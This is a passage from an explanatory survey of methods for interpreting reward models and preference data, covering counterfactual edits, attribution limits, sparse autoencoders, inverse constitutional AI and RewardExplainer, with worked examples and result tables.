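Selected examples also give a false impression of how often things happen. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when a person teaches a robot an objective, the best behaviour for teaching can differ from the best behaviour for doing the job. Someone who watches five clips containing two crashes can't tell whether the system crashes every day or once in ten years. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, which takes only a few words per clip.

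### Editing an answer until the preference flips

For a reward model, a plain example is a pair of answers, marked with the one the model scored higher. Like a robot's detour, it is ambiguous, because the higher-scoring answer may be safer, shorter and more polite all at once. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to separate these possible reasons in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* by changing one quality at a time and scoring the answer again.

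Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 2 points and the rejected one 1. If a ruder version of the preferred answer scores 1.3, it still wins, so politeness alone didn't decide the preference. If a more harmful version scores 0.5, the preference flips. Researchers call an edit that flips the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual.

Jiang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the edits. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity or length, it picked out the related words in an answer, then rewrote the answer around those words. It made the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better, which gave 30 edited answers for each pair.

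They tried this on three small reward models and three preference datasets. In the two datasets with short answers, they found at least one flip in each direction for 69% and 80% of pairs. In the third, where answers ran to about 800 words, the figure was only 33%. With two other ways of generating edits, it never exceeded 26%. This kind of explanation is therefore often unavailable, especially for long answers.

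The edits revealed a difference between two of the reward models that a reviewer who saw only their verdicts would have missed. Given a pair of answers about a private phone number, both models preferred the one that declined to give out the information over the one that tried to identify the number's owner. The first model changed its preference when the refusal became less appropriate in tone, less relevant or less assertive, among other edits. The second changed its preference for only two of its five most influential edits, those for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice.

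The edits also exposed a fault in this second model. It correctly preferred an answer that avoided helping someone bet on dog fights, but it scored that answer higher when the edit added disrespectful language towards the user. A reviewer who read only the original pair would have had no reason to suspect this. The researchers found similar preferences in two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each.

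Thirty edits per pair is a lot to read, so Jiang and colleagues also counted how often each attribute flipped the preference across many pairs. They then presented the pair whose edits best matched this overall pattern as representative. This saves attention, but a typical pair is unlikely to reveal a rare fault.

Edits reduce ambiguity only among the attributes that somebody thought to list. None of the 15 attributes would have led directly to OpenAI's discovery that its reward signal favoured goblins. The attributes are also broad, and rewriting an answer to be less clear may also change its length or accuracy. When He and colleagues used this method as a baseline for RewardExplainer, only 19% to 23% of the baseline's explanations passed their checks in both directions.

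Jiang and colleagues assessed the edits with automatic measures, such as how many words had changed, and by examining particular cases themselves. The closest recent tests on people used other systems. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports an online study where people judged whether an agent had improved after an update. They judged more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in situations chosen to bring out the contrast than when they saw other pairs of runs. These chosen comparisons also counteracted their tendency to assume that feedback always improves an agent.

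*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) concerns people who want to know what they could change to get credit. The paper, which includes a two-day study with 41 participants, argues that the smallest change by a computer's measure may not be the one that takes a person the least effort. Likewise, an edit that changes only four words of an answer could be harder for a reviewer to interpret than one that rewrites a whole sentence.

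## What is lost when only the most influential features are shown?

Thirty edited answers per pair are too many for most reviewers, so a developer might instead give them a list of the features that moved the score most. Software makes this list using attribution, which means dividing the credit for a score among the features. The saliency maps in the war game were one form of attribution.

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, gets the model's score for each, fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, and uses the weights as the explanation. Shapley values come from game theory, where they split winnings among players who earned them together. The calculation starts from a baseline without the features, adds them one at a time, records how much each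 addition changes the score, and averages over every possible order. SHAP is a widely used version.

This averaging causes trouble when features matter only together. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points for a polite tone and subtracts 8 if an answer gives step-by-step instructions for a dangerous task. A polite guide to rewiring a live socket then scores −3. Neither the steps nor the danger lowers the score alone, so whichever one the calculation adds second gets the whole −8. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each averages −4.

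| Feature | Shapley value | Change in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | +5 | −5 |
| Step-by-step instructions | −4 | +8 |
| Dangerous task | −4 | +8 |

Politeness tops the ranking, although removing either of the other features would change the score more. A step-by-step cake recipe loses no points, but a reader might also conclude that step-by-step instructions always lower the score by 4 points. Testing one feature at a time can be even worse. Adding only steps or only danger to a one-line reply about cakes doesn't change its score, so both features get zero and the list omits the safety rule.

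Treating the two features as one entry, "step-by-step instructions for a dangerous task", would give the correct −8. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for this kind of grouping by proving that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed. But someone has to find the right groups, and 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

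### What can a reader conclude from an attribution?

An attribution can mislead even when only one feature matters. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are "complete" and "linear". SHAP is one, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients on a straight path from a baseline to the case. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the score of the case and the average score in the baseline:

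φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here f is the model, x is the case and each φ is the attribution of one feature. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Because of completeness, an attribution compares an answer with the baseline, but reviewers usually want to know how changing the answer would affect its score. Suppose a reward model scores answers on length alone, giving 10 points for 300 words and one point less for every 50 words above or below that, and the baseline answers average 7 points. A 400-word answer scores 8, so length gets an attribution of +1, even though adding 50 words would lower the score. Length gets an attribution of zero for a 150-word answer, which scores 7, even though adding 50 words would raise the score.

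Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem can arise for any case and any feature if the model comes from a rich enough family, such as neural networks of reasonable size. Such a family includes a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the case, because changing a model's behaviour far from the case can shift the baseline average without changing anything nearby. So no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

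The theorem rules out some natural inferences. A positive attribution doesn't establish that increasing the feature would raise the score, a zero doesn't establish that the score is insensitive to the feature, and different attributions for two models don't establish that the models behave differently near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

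But the theorem concerns guarantees across a whole family of models, so an attribution may still be right about a particular one. For a plain weighted sum, these methods recover the model's behaviour. Gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, are reliable for small enough changes. The proof also assumes features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly apply to features that are either present or absent, as in the live-socket example.

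The researchers also tested attribution methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of these networks was a reward model, though the networks inside reward models are at least as complex.

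A more dependable approach is to change the feature and score the case again, many times. In one calculation, about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect at least 90% of the cases where a model was sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. A computer can do this scoring without using the reviewer's time, but someone has to decide which question to ask.

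### Using attribution to decide what to test

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used attribution to generate guesses, then tested them by editing the input. They trained neural networks to predict the true reward in small grid worlds and Atari games, without human feedback.

In one grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which could be in either of two corners. The network received pictures of the grid from before and after each move. The program that defined the true reward found the goal in the first picture and checked whether the agent covered it in the second. But the network's gradients were large almost only for the second picture.

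The researchers guessed that the network had learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible, because the agent must then be standing on it. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, the reward was about 0, and when they added many goals, it was negative.

In the game Seaquest, the saliency maps highlighted the score display, which changes when the player earns a point, so the network could predict rewards without learning much about the game. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to help, the network relied mostly on the ball's position.

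The faulty reward function in the grid world did little harm. Agents trained on it earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the correct function, even in a new world with two goals. The function would fail badly in a world with an object that removed the goals, because the agent would earn its reward by reaching that object. Attribution couldn't distinguish between these situations. It shows what the reward depends on, but some of that dependence may not affect behaviour. This is a reason to simplify a reward function before examining it, as Jenner and Gleave later did.

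Michaud and colleagues could interpret their maps because each picture had only 121 squares and they knew what the squares meant. A map of an 800-word answer might highlight 40 words, and the reviewer would have to work out what those words have in common.

### Finding features that nobody listed

A sparse autoencoder looks for more meaningful features. Language models represent a text as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild this list from a few ingredients:

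x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and z measures how strongly that pattern is present in a particular text. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to the original list while leaving nearly all the z values at zero. Because so few patterns are active in each text, a pattern often represents something people can name, such as the use of emojis.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to seven preference datasets. For each preference pair, they converted each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a separate autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. Each autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A feature's value was positive if answer A had more of it and negative if answer B did.

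To name a feature, a language model read five pairs of answers where the feature was strong and described what distinguished the answers. Another model then read 300 new pairs and judged which answer in each pair fitted the description better. The researchers measured fidelity as the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values, and dropped descriptions without a statistically significant correlation.

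They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the feature's association with people's choices after controlling for length. The regression can't show that the feature caused those choices.

In one case, the list could be used to find both a fault and the data that needed repair. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, typically one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied. The researchers reversed the recorded preference in 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its scores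 on other abilities did not noticeably fall.

### How much do 32 features explain?

Movva and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the features predicted people's choices. The AUC is the probability that the model gives answer A a higher chance of winning in a pair where people chose A than in a pair where they chose answer B. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

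For example, suppose a model gives A chances of 0.8 and 0.4 in two pairs that A won, and 0.6 and 0.3 in two pairs that B won. Of the four possible comparisons, only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75.

The researchers reported AUCs on five of the datasets for a weighted sum of the 32 features, a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers, and a reward model they trained on the same choices. The last column shows how much the 32 features kept of the reward model's improvement over 0.5.

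| Dataset | Reward model | All 1,536 numbers | 32 features | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The 67% is an average, and results vary widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the short list would give a reviewer nearly everything the reward model could predict, but on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, it leaves out more than two-thirds of the improvement.

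These results apply only to questions without a correct answer, because the researchers removed prompts about subjects such as maths and coding. The figures therefore don't show how well 32 features would explain preferences between a right proof and a wrong one.

A reader of the list may also predict people's choices less accurately than the features do, because the AUC is calculated from the features' numerical values, which the descriptions capture imperfectly. On Chatbot Arena, only 22 of the 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity test, and only seven of those had a statistically significant link with people's choices. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and looking at actual pairs.

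They also checked the features against the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. In 5,000 such cases, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. But the judge was told to ignore direction, so if an annotator praised an answer for discussing AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The result therefore suggests that the features often concern the right subject, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the preference correctly.

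Movva and colleagues had three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rate 47 of the most predictive features from each dataset. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Weaker features might have done less well. The raters also did not have to find a fault or predict a choice. Movva and colleagues found more statistically significant features than Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that summarises preferences as written principles.

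### What is in the missing third?

Movva and colleagues found that lengthening the list of features barely improved predictions, and that the extra features were more repetitive and harder to interpret. However, they expect that more varied datasets could need more than 32 features.

Judging by the table, a longer list probably wouldn't help much. Even a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers kept an average of only 77% of the reward model's improvement, so about 23 of the 33 missing percentage points were lost before the autoencoder's reduction to 32 features.

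Interactions between features probably account for some of those 23 points. A reward model can represent a rule like the one about dangerous instructions, but a weighted sum can't. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found signs of interactions in HH-RLHF, the dataset where the short list did worst. They gave language models four extra features for each answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The models had AUCs below 0.74 without these features, and the best reached 0.84 with them. Each feature had a weak effect on its own, but their interactions influenced the preferences the models learned.

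A feature's effect can depend on context, which is a kind of interaction. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability reduced an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that annotators were rejecting irrelevant lectures. People had asked for formal outfits or help with building a website, and one answer lectured them about sustainability. A reviewer who saw only the feature might infer that the annotators disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The same feature might count in favour of an answer about recycling, but the list has only one entry for both situations.

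Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt in the text they converted into numbers didn't consistently improve predictions. This doesn't rule out context as an explanation, because each number's weight in a weighted sum stays the same whatever the other numbers are, so adding the prompt can't reverse the effect of sustainability.

Converting an answer of several hundred words into 1,536 numbers may also lose some detail. A single wrong date could decide a person's choice but hardly change the numbers.

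Reducing the set to 32 features loses the other ten points. Rare features are probably among the losses, because they barely affect the average error that the autoencoder is trained to minimize. They may or may not matter for safety. Other losses may be hard to describe briefly. For example, an experienced editor can often tell that an explanation is pitched slightly too high for its reader without being able to say which property makes it so.

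A list for a whole dataset also hides disagreement between people. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points was the least popular feature overall, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred it.

All of this is about people's choices, but a reward model trained on those choices may have learned something else, as the comparison of Gemma and Llama showed.

### Features inside a reward model

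In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) described a reward model by applying sparse autoencoders to its internal activations. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on HH-RLHF. They found 32,000 features in each of the six layers they studied. They used a quick approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to affect the score most, then removed those one at a time to measure their real effects.

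Some of the features showed flaws in the model's scoring. The model penalised web addresses and gave higher scores to answers that included "Thank you. No problem!" or a false admission of error. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but often left part of the difference in score unexplained.

A reader of their post searched the training data and found 940 pairs where only the rejected answer contained a secure web address, and 199 where only the preferred answer did. "Penalises web addresses" is a fair summary of the tendency, but someone using it to predict the preferred answer would be wrong in about one in six of these pairs. The model was small and poorly trained even for its time, so current reward models may not have such crude tendencies.

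Other researchers have built reward models out of nameable features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They placed a sparse autoencoder halfway through a Llama model and discarded the later layers. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

This has the same form as the garden robot's reward function. For each answer, the formula shows exactly how many points each feature contributed, so reviewers don't need to estimate attributions. How the answer's words activate the features remains hidden in the layers below.

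SARM seems to have lost no accuracy by working this way. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while a conventional reward model built on a similar Llama model scored 71.8. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe answers to risky requests and left other scores largely unchanged.

But the formula is much longer than the robot's. The version built on a 3-billion-parameter model has 49,152 features, of which 144 are active for each answer. At 20 words per description, reading the full list once would take about 68 hours. Zhang and colleagues consider interpreting the features by hand infeasible, so they had GPT-4o describe them from examples.

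A feature's description can make it seem better than its examples do. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as covering communication, privacy and ethical considerations, and reported no clear exceptions. Yet one of the feature's three examples is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. A reviewer who read only the label, "Ethical considerations", would not suspect that the reward model might be rewarding a polite sign-off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people care about.

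A shorter list of features doesn't necessarily make a reward model easier to read. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected 256 features from an existing autoencoder, half more common in preferred answers and half in rejected ones. It measured how strongly a language model's internal activations pointed in each feature's direction, then fed the 256 results into a small neural network that produced the score.

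The table shows how often different inputs led to the correct choice on three datasets, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internal numbers | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The selected directions lost almost no accuracy, but random directions came within three percentage points of them. Almost any large enough set of directions retains much of the information, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the named features explain the model's preferences.

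Liu and colleagues looked up descriptions of the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true. They considered four directly related to judging correctness, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another for jokes and pranks. Even with good descriptions of 256 features, a reviewer would not know how the small network combines them. Accuracy fell when the researchers selected fewer features, so cutting the list to a readable length would have made the network less accurate.

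### How long could the full list be?

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many separate considerations people mention when they judge answers. It started with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written comments on each answer. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no principles, such as whether an answer had "clarity", and cited the words that supported each one.

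This produced about 1.2 million principles. The researchers kept only those where all the annotators of an answer made much the same point. After merging duplicates for the same answer, they had about 33,000, of which 1,414 were distinct. Earlier systems used fixed lists of about ten principles for safety or maths, and 200 for more general use.

The actual number of distinct considerations could be lower or higher than 1,414. Some entries overlap, such as "clarity" and "clarity of guidance", so a careful editor could shorten the list. But the strict filter discarded anything that only one annotator noticed, and annotators could only mention considerations they were aware of.

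Reading 1,414 short phrases would take less than 20 minutes. Weighing them against each other is harder, because they form almost a million pairs that could conflict, compared with 496 pairs for a list of 32. The comments seldom indicate how much accuracy is worth sacrificing for clarity. Most of the principles are also a single word, so a reader who knew how much accuracy to sacrifice would still have to decide what counts as clear.

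## What is lost in a summary in plain language?

A full sentence can be more specific than a single word such as "clarity". With "Choose the answer that explains its technical terms", for example, readers know what to check. A short list of such sentences, or principles, is probably the easiest description of a learned objective to read. It is harder to test, because a person or a program has to apply the principles to get any decisions from them.

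### Turning choices into principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution), and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They started with people's recorded choices between pairs of answers and looked for principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. These principles describe a preference dataset, not a reward model trained on it.

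They treat this as a compression problem. The aim is to find the list c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

Here p_o is the recorded choices, p_M(c) is the choices that language model M makes when it follows the list, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Because M is part of the formula, the best list for one model may not be the best for another model or for a person.

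Nobody can try every possible list, so the method takes five steps:

1. A language model looks at one preference pair at a time, along with the recorded choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The software picks one principle at random from each group and discards the rest.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle separately to the pairs. For each pair, it votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant.
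5. The software drops principles that seldom apply, ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

The first results came from models that are now old. Given 30 invented pairs that followed three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the method often produced principles close to those rules. A harder test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs in which people chose the answer that followed an instruction better. The researchers reversed every choice, so the worse answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles, and 66% of those in 65 new pairs when given a list of principles derived from 65 other pairs.

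GPT-4o clearly got useful information from the list there, but with the original choices the list made almost no difference. GPT-4o's preferences were already close to the people's, so it did about as well when the researchers asked it for the better answer without the list. High agreement in such a case is poor evidence that the principles explain the choices.

The method can still turn up preferences that no developer would write down. One principle was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of pairs in two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and matched people's choices in 57% to 58% of those pairs. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that different lists can fit the choices equally well. They also warn that the data may contain harmful preferences even if the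 list has no harmful principles.

### The reader supplies part of the rule

A plain-language summary can list tendencies that conflict. He et al. summarised the preferences of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, as 15 general tendencies. One is to favour plain answers without unnecessary commentary or digression, and another is to favour answers that go beyond the question by adding relevant background.

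Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is "Canberra", and the other adds that the city was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Anna and Ben have read the same summary, and neither has misread it, but they disagree about which answer will win. Anna predicts the short one because she considers the history a digression, while Ben predicts the longer one because he considers the history relevant background.

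Suppose the principles conflict in 30 out of 100 pairs, the longer answer wins all 30, and both readers are right about the other 70. Ben's predictions are 100% accurate and Anna's are 70% accurate. If a developer tested the summary only on Ben, it would seem to explain everything, even though Ben himself supplied the rule that decided those 30 pairs.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They tested 18 combinations of a dataset (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena or PRISM) and one of six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For each combination, they selected 30 principles from those they had derived from 520 or 800 pairs. They then tried several executors, which are ways of turning the principles into a decision, on held-out pairs.

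One executor was a language model that read the whole list and chose an answer. For the others, a language model had recorded a separate vote for the answer each principle favoured. These executors took a majority vote, followed the most accurate principle that applied, or fed the votes into one or more decision trees. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations, for the original method and for a refined version.

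| Executor | Correct, original | Correct, refined | Agrees with language model, original | Agrees with language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

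With the original principles, the language model beat the majority vote by only 3.8 percentage points, but the two disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Because one of them had to be right whenever they disagreed, the language model alone was right on 15.2% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. A reviewer who predicted the language model's choice by counting up the principles would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

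The language model applying the list can ignore a vague principle, add a consideration that the list lacks, or settle a conflict according to its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the model rather than the list. The AlpacaEval result supports this, since GPT-4o could match people's choices without any principles. On the reversed choices, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing, even with the lists that had worked for GPT-4o.

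When Findeis and colleagues left near-duplicate principles in the list, agreement with the reversed AlpacaEval choices improved. They suspect that repeating a principle helps to overcome a model's own preferences. A duplicate counts twice in a majority vote, but a human reader would probably skip it.

An accuracy figure also depends on which pairs the researchers tested. Clifford and colleagues chose the principles whose majority vote was most accurate on the original pairs. On those pairs, the vote was 69.5% accurate and the language model was 66.4% accurate. On new pairs, the vote's accuracy fell to 60.7%, while the model's fell only to 64.5%. A developer who reported only the results on the original pairs would make the majority vote look like the more accurate way to apply the principles.

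### Writing the exceptions down

The refined version tests each candidate principle on a small sample and discards the weak ones. If a principle does only moderately well, a language model rewrites it based on cases where it succeeded and failed. The original method produced principles such as preferring "more specific hashtags". One refined principle is to prefer "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

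That exception makes the sentence longer, but the reader no longer has to resolve the conflict. Other exceptions add words without resolving much. For example, one refined principle is to prefer accurate, actionable instructions unless correctness is the main concern, and in that case to prefer accuracy.

Refinement reduced the language model's advantage over the majority vote from 3.8 points to 0.9, which is well within the margin of error. The two still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs, but a developer could make the majority vote the official rule with little loss of accuracy, and a reviewer would then at least know how the principles combine. A single tree remained less accurate, which is consistent with how hard it is to write a majority vote as a small tree.

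### Do two readers understand a principle in the same way?

Even a majority vote depends on how somebody reads each principle. Clifford and colleagues took 60 of the original principles and had all six models apply them to the same pairs. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time about whether a principle applied. When both thought it did, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its detailed results show that this figure belongs to the refined principles.)

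Some of this disagreement would appear even with a single model. When the same model applied the same principles twice, with its randomness set to the minimum, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time, so we would expect about 19.5 points of the 27.8% disagreement between models from running one model twice. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for part of the rest, since the other five agreed with each other about 75% of the time.

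Different models also find different principles in the same data. On PRISM, which contains conversations about values and controversial topics, a list from DeepSeek's model matched 65.7% of new choices and one from GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. The DeepSeek list emphasised understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships. The GPT-4o-mini list emphasised inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice, including advice on managing cash flow. A reviewer would get a different idea of what people valued from each list, and couldn't tell from the accuracy figures which was closer to the truth.

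One remedy is to train a model to apply principles. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a principle stated in words and ranks answers by how well they follow it. They found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles and that theirs did much better.

But their test leaves out most of the cases where readers would disagree. Four language models judged the answers, and the researchers kept only the parts of each ranking that enough of the four supported. Two people then checked every ranking, and the researchers discarded any that either rejected. The two agreed 89% of the time, but they approved most rankings, so they would often have agreed by chance. On a measure that corrects for this, their agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. A good score on this test shows that a model can apply a principle when its meaning is fairly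 clear.

### Would a longer list help?

Clifford and colleagues also varied the number of principles. With the refined method, the majority vote gained little accuracy beyond 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena it became less accurate, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. They didn't repeat this test with the language model as executor, which might have ignored the weaker principles.

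Thirty principles of 20 words each would take two or three minutes to read, so reading time doesn't limit a list like this. Weighing the principles against each other would take much longer.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made a much larger attempt to put preferences into words. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on stories, decisions on academic papers and choices of answers to maths questions. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared a model trained on the texts with one given only the texts' scores on written criteria. Some criteria were simple checks a program could run, while language models judged the rest.

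Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC for predicting upvotes on short stories from 0.607 to 0.665. Adding more criteria would raise it to an estimated 0.668 at most, while the model trained on the texts reached 0.792. With 8 criteria, the summary kept 37% of that model's improvement over guessing, and with 144 it kept 57%.

Stories were unusually hard. The criteria kept at least 85% of the improvement in coding, maths, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. A reader with only the list would probably do worse than this, because the researchers trained a model to combine the scores.

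Spangher and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the gap. Better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the scores didn't close it. They also removed the influence of many superficial cues that the full model might have used. For the stories, this lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, but most of the gap remained.

Two people then looked at texts that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, which they could name but found hard to describe further. "Choose the more original story" is easy to write down, but applying it requires knowing what other people have already written.

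A developer might instead ask people what they value, but their answers can leave out a lot. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) used the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as strongly linked to the ratings as measures of the seven qualities. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11. A list of stated priorities may therefore be honest but still be a poor guide to what a reward model would learn from the same people's ratings.

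### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

In RewardExplainer, He and colleagues checked each stated reason by editing the answers. Adding the behaviour given as the reason to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one's. They also used these two tests to train the explainer, the language model that gave the reasons.

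The explainer first learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then proposed several behaviours for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model edited the answers to test each behaviour. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer the behaviours that passed both tests.

The final evaluation used 300 new pairs, with three behaviours for each. Across three reward models and three sizes of explainer, 38% to 48% of the behaviours passed both tests, compared with 25% to 40% before the explainer learned from the reward model's scores. A score only has to move in the right direction by any amount to pass a test, so about a quarter of the behaviours would have passed both if the edits had changed the scores at random.

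Prediction looked much better, with 82% to 92% correct. A language model was given the two answers and one of the named behaviours, and chose the answer that showed more of that behaviour. The prediction counted as correct if that answer had the higher score.

This is easier than it sounds, because the explainer was given the same two answers and told which had won, so it only had to name a visible difference between them. If only the winning answer had a semicolon, "uses semicolons" would correctly predict the winner, even if punctuation had no effect on the reward model's scores. The 82% to 92% figures therefore don't measure how well a reviewer could use these explanations to predict scores for new answers.

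Clumsy editing probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because two language models rated a sample of the edits from 1 to 10 on how well they changed only the intended behaviour, and the averages were above 9.

Even a neat edit can change more than one thing. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving background. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and mentioned cattle having wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but also made the answer more clearly correct. The removal test was cleaner because the other response was already correct. Moving its direct answer further down lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Directness seems to matter here, but the first test probably exaggerates its effect.

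A genuine reason can also hide a fault. Another user asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers, giving 4.81 points to one that worked step by step to v = 24 and 2.39 to one that just stated v = 4. The explainer gave the step-by-step explanation as the reason for the higher score, and this reason passed both tests. A reviewer who read only "provides a step-by-step explanation" would probably approve, without learning that the preferred answer was wrong despite its confident derivation.

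### Using the reasons to correct a reward model

He and colleagues looked for faults in a reward model by examining cases where it disagreed with people's choices. They kept the behaviours that passed both tests in those cases, and a language model grouped them into likely biases. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six likely biases, including ones towards padding, formal language and precise statements of uncertainty. For example, the reward model might favour an answer that adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate without any basis for the figure.

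To make the retraining data, GPT-4o added one of these behaviours to the rejected answer in ordinary preference pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if a second check showed that the preferred answer was still better in substance. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

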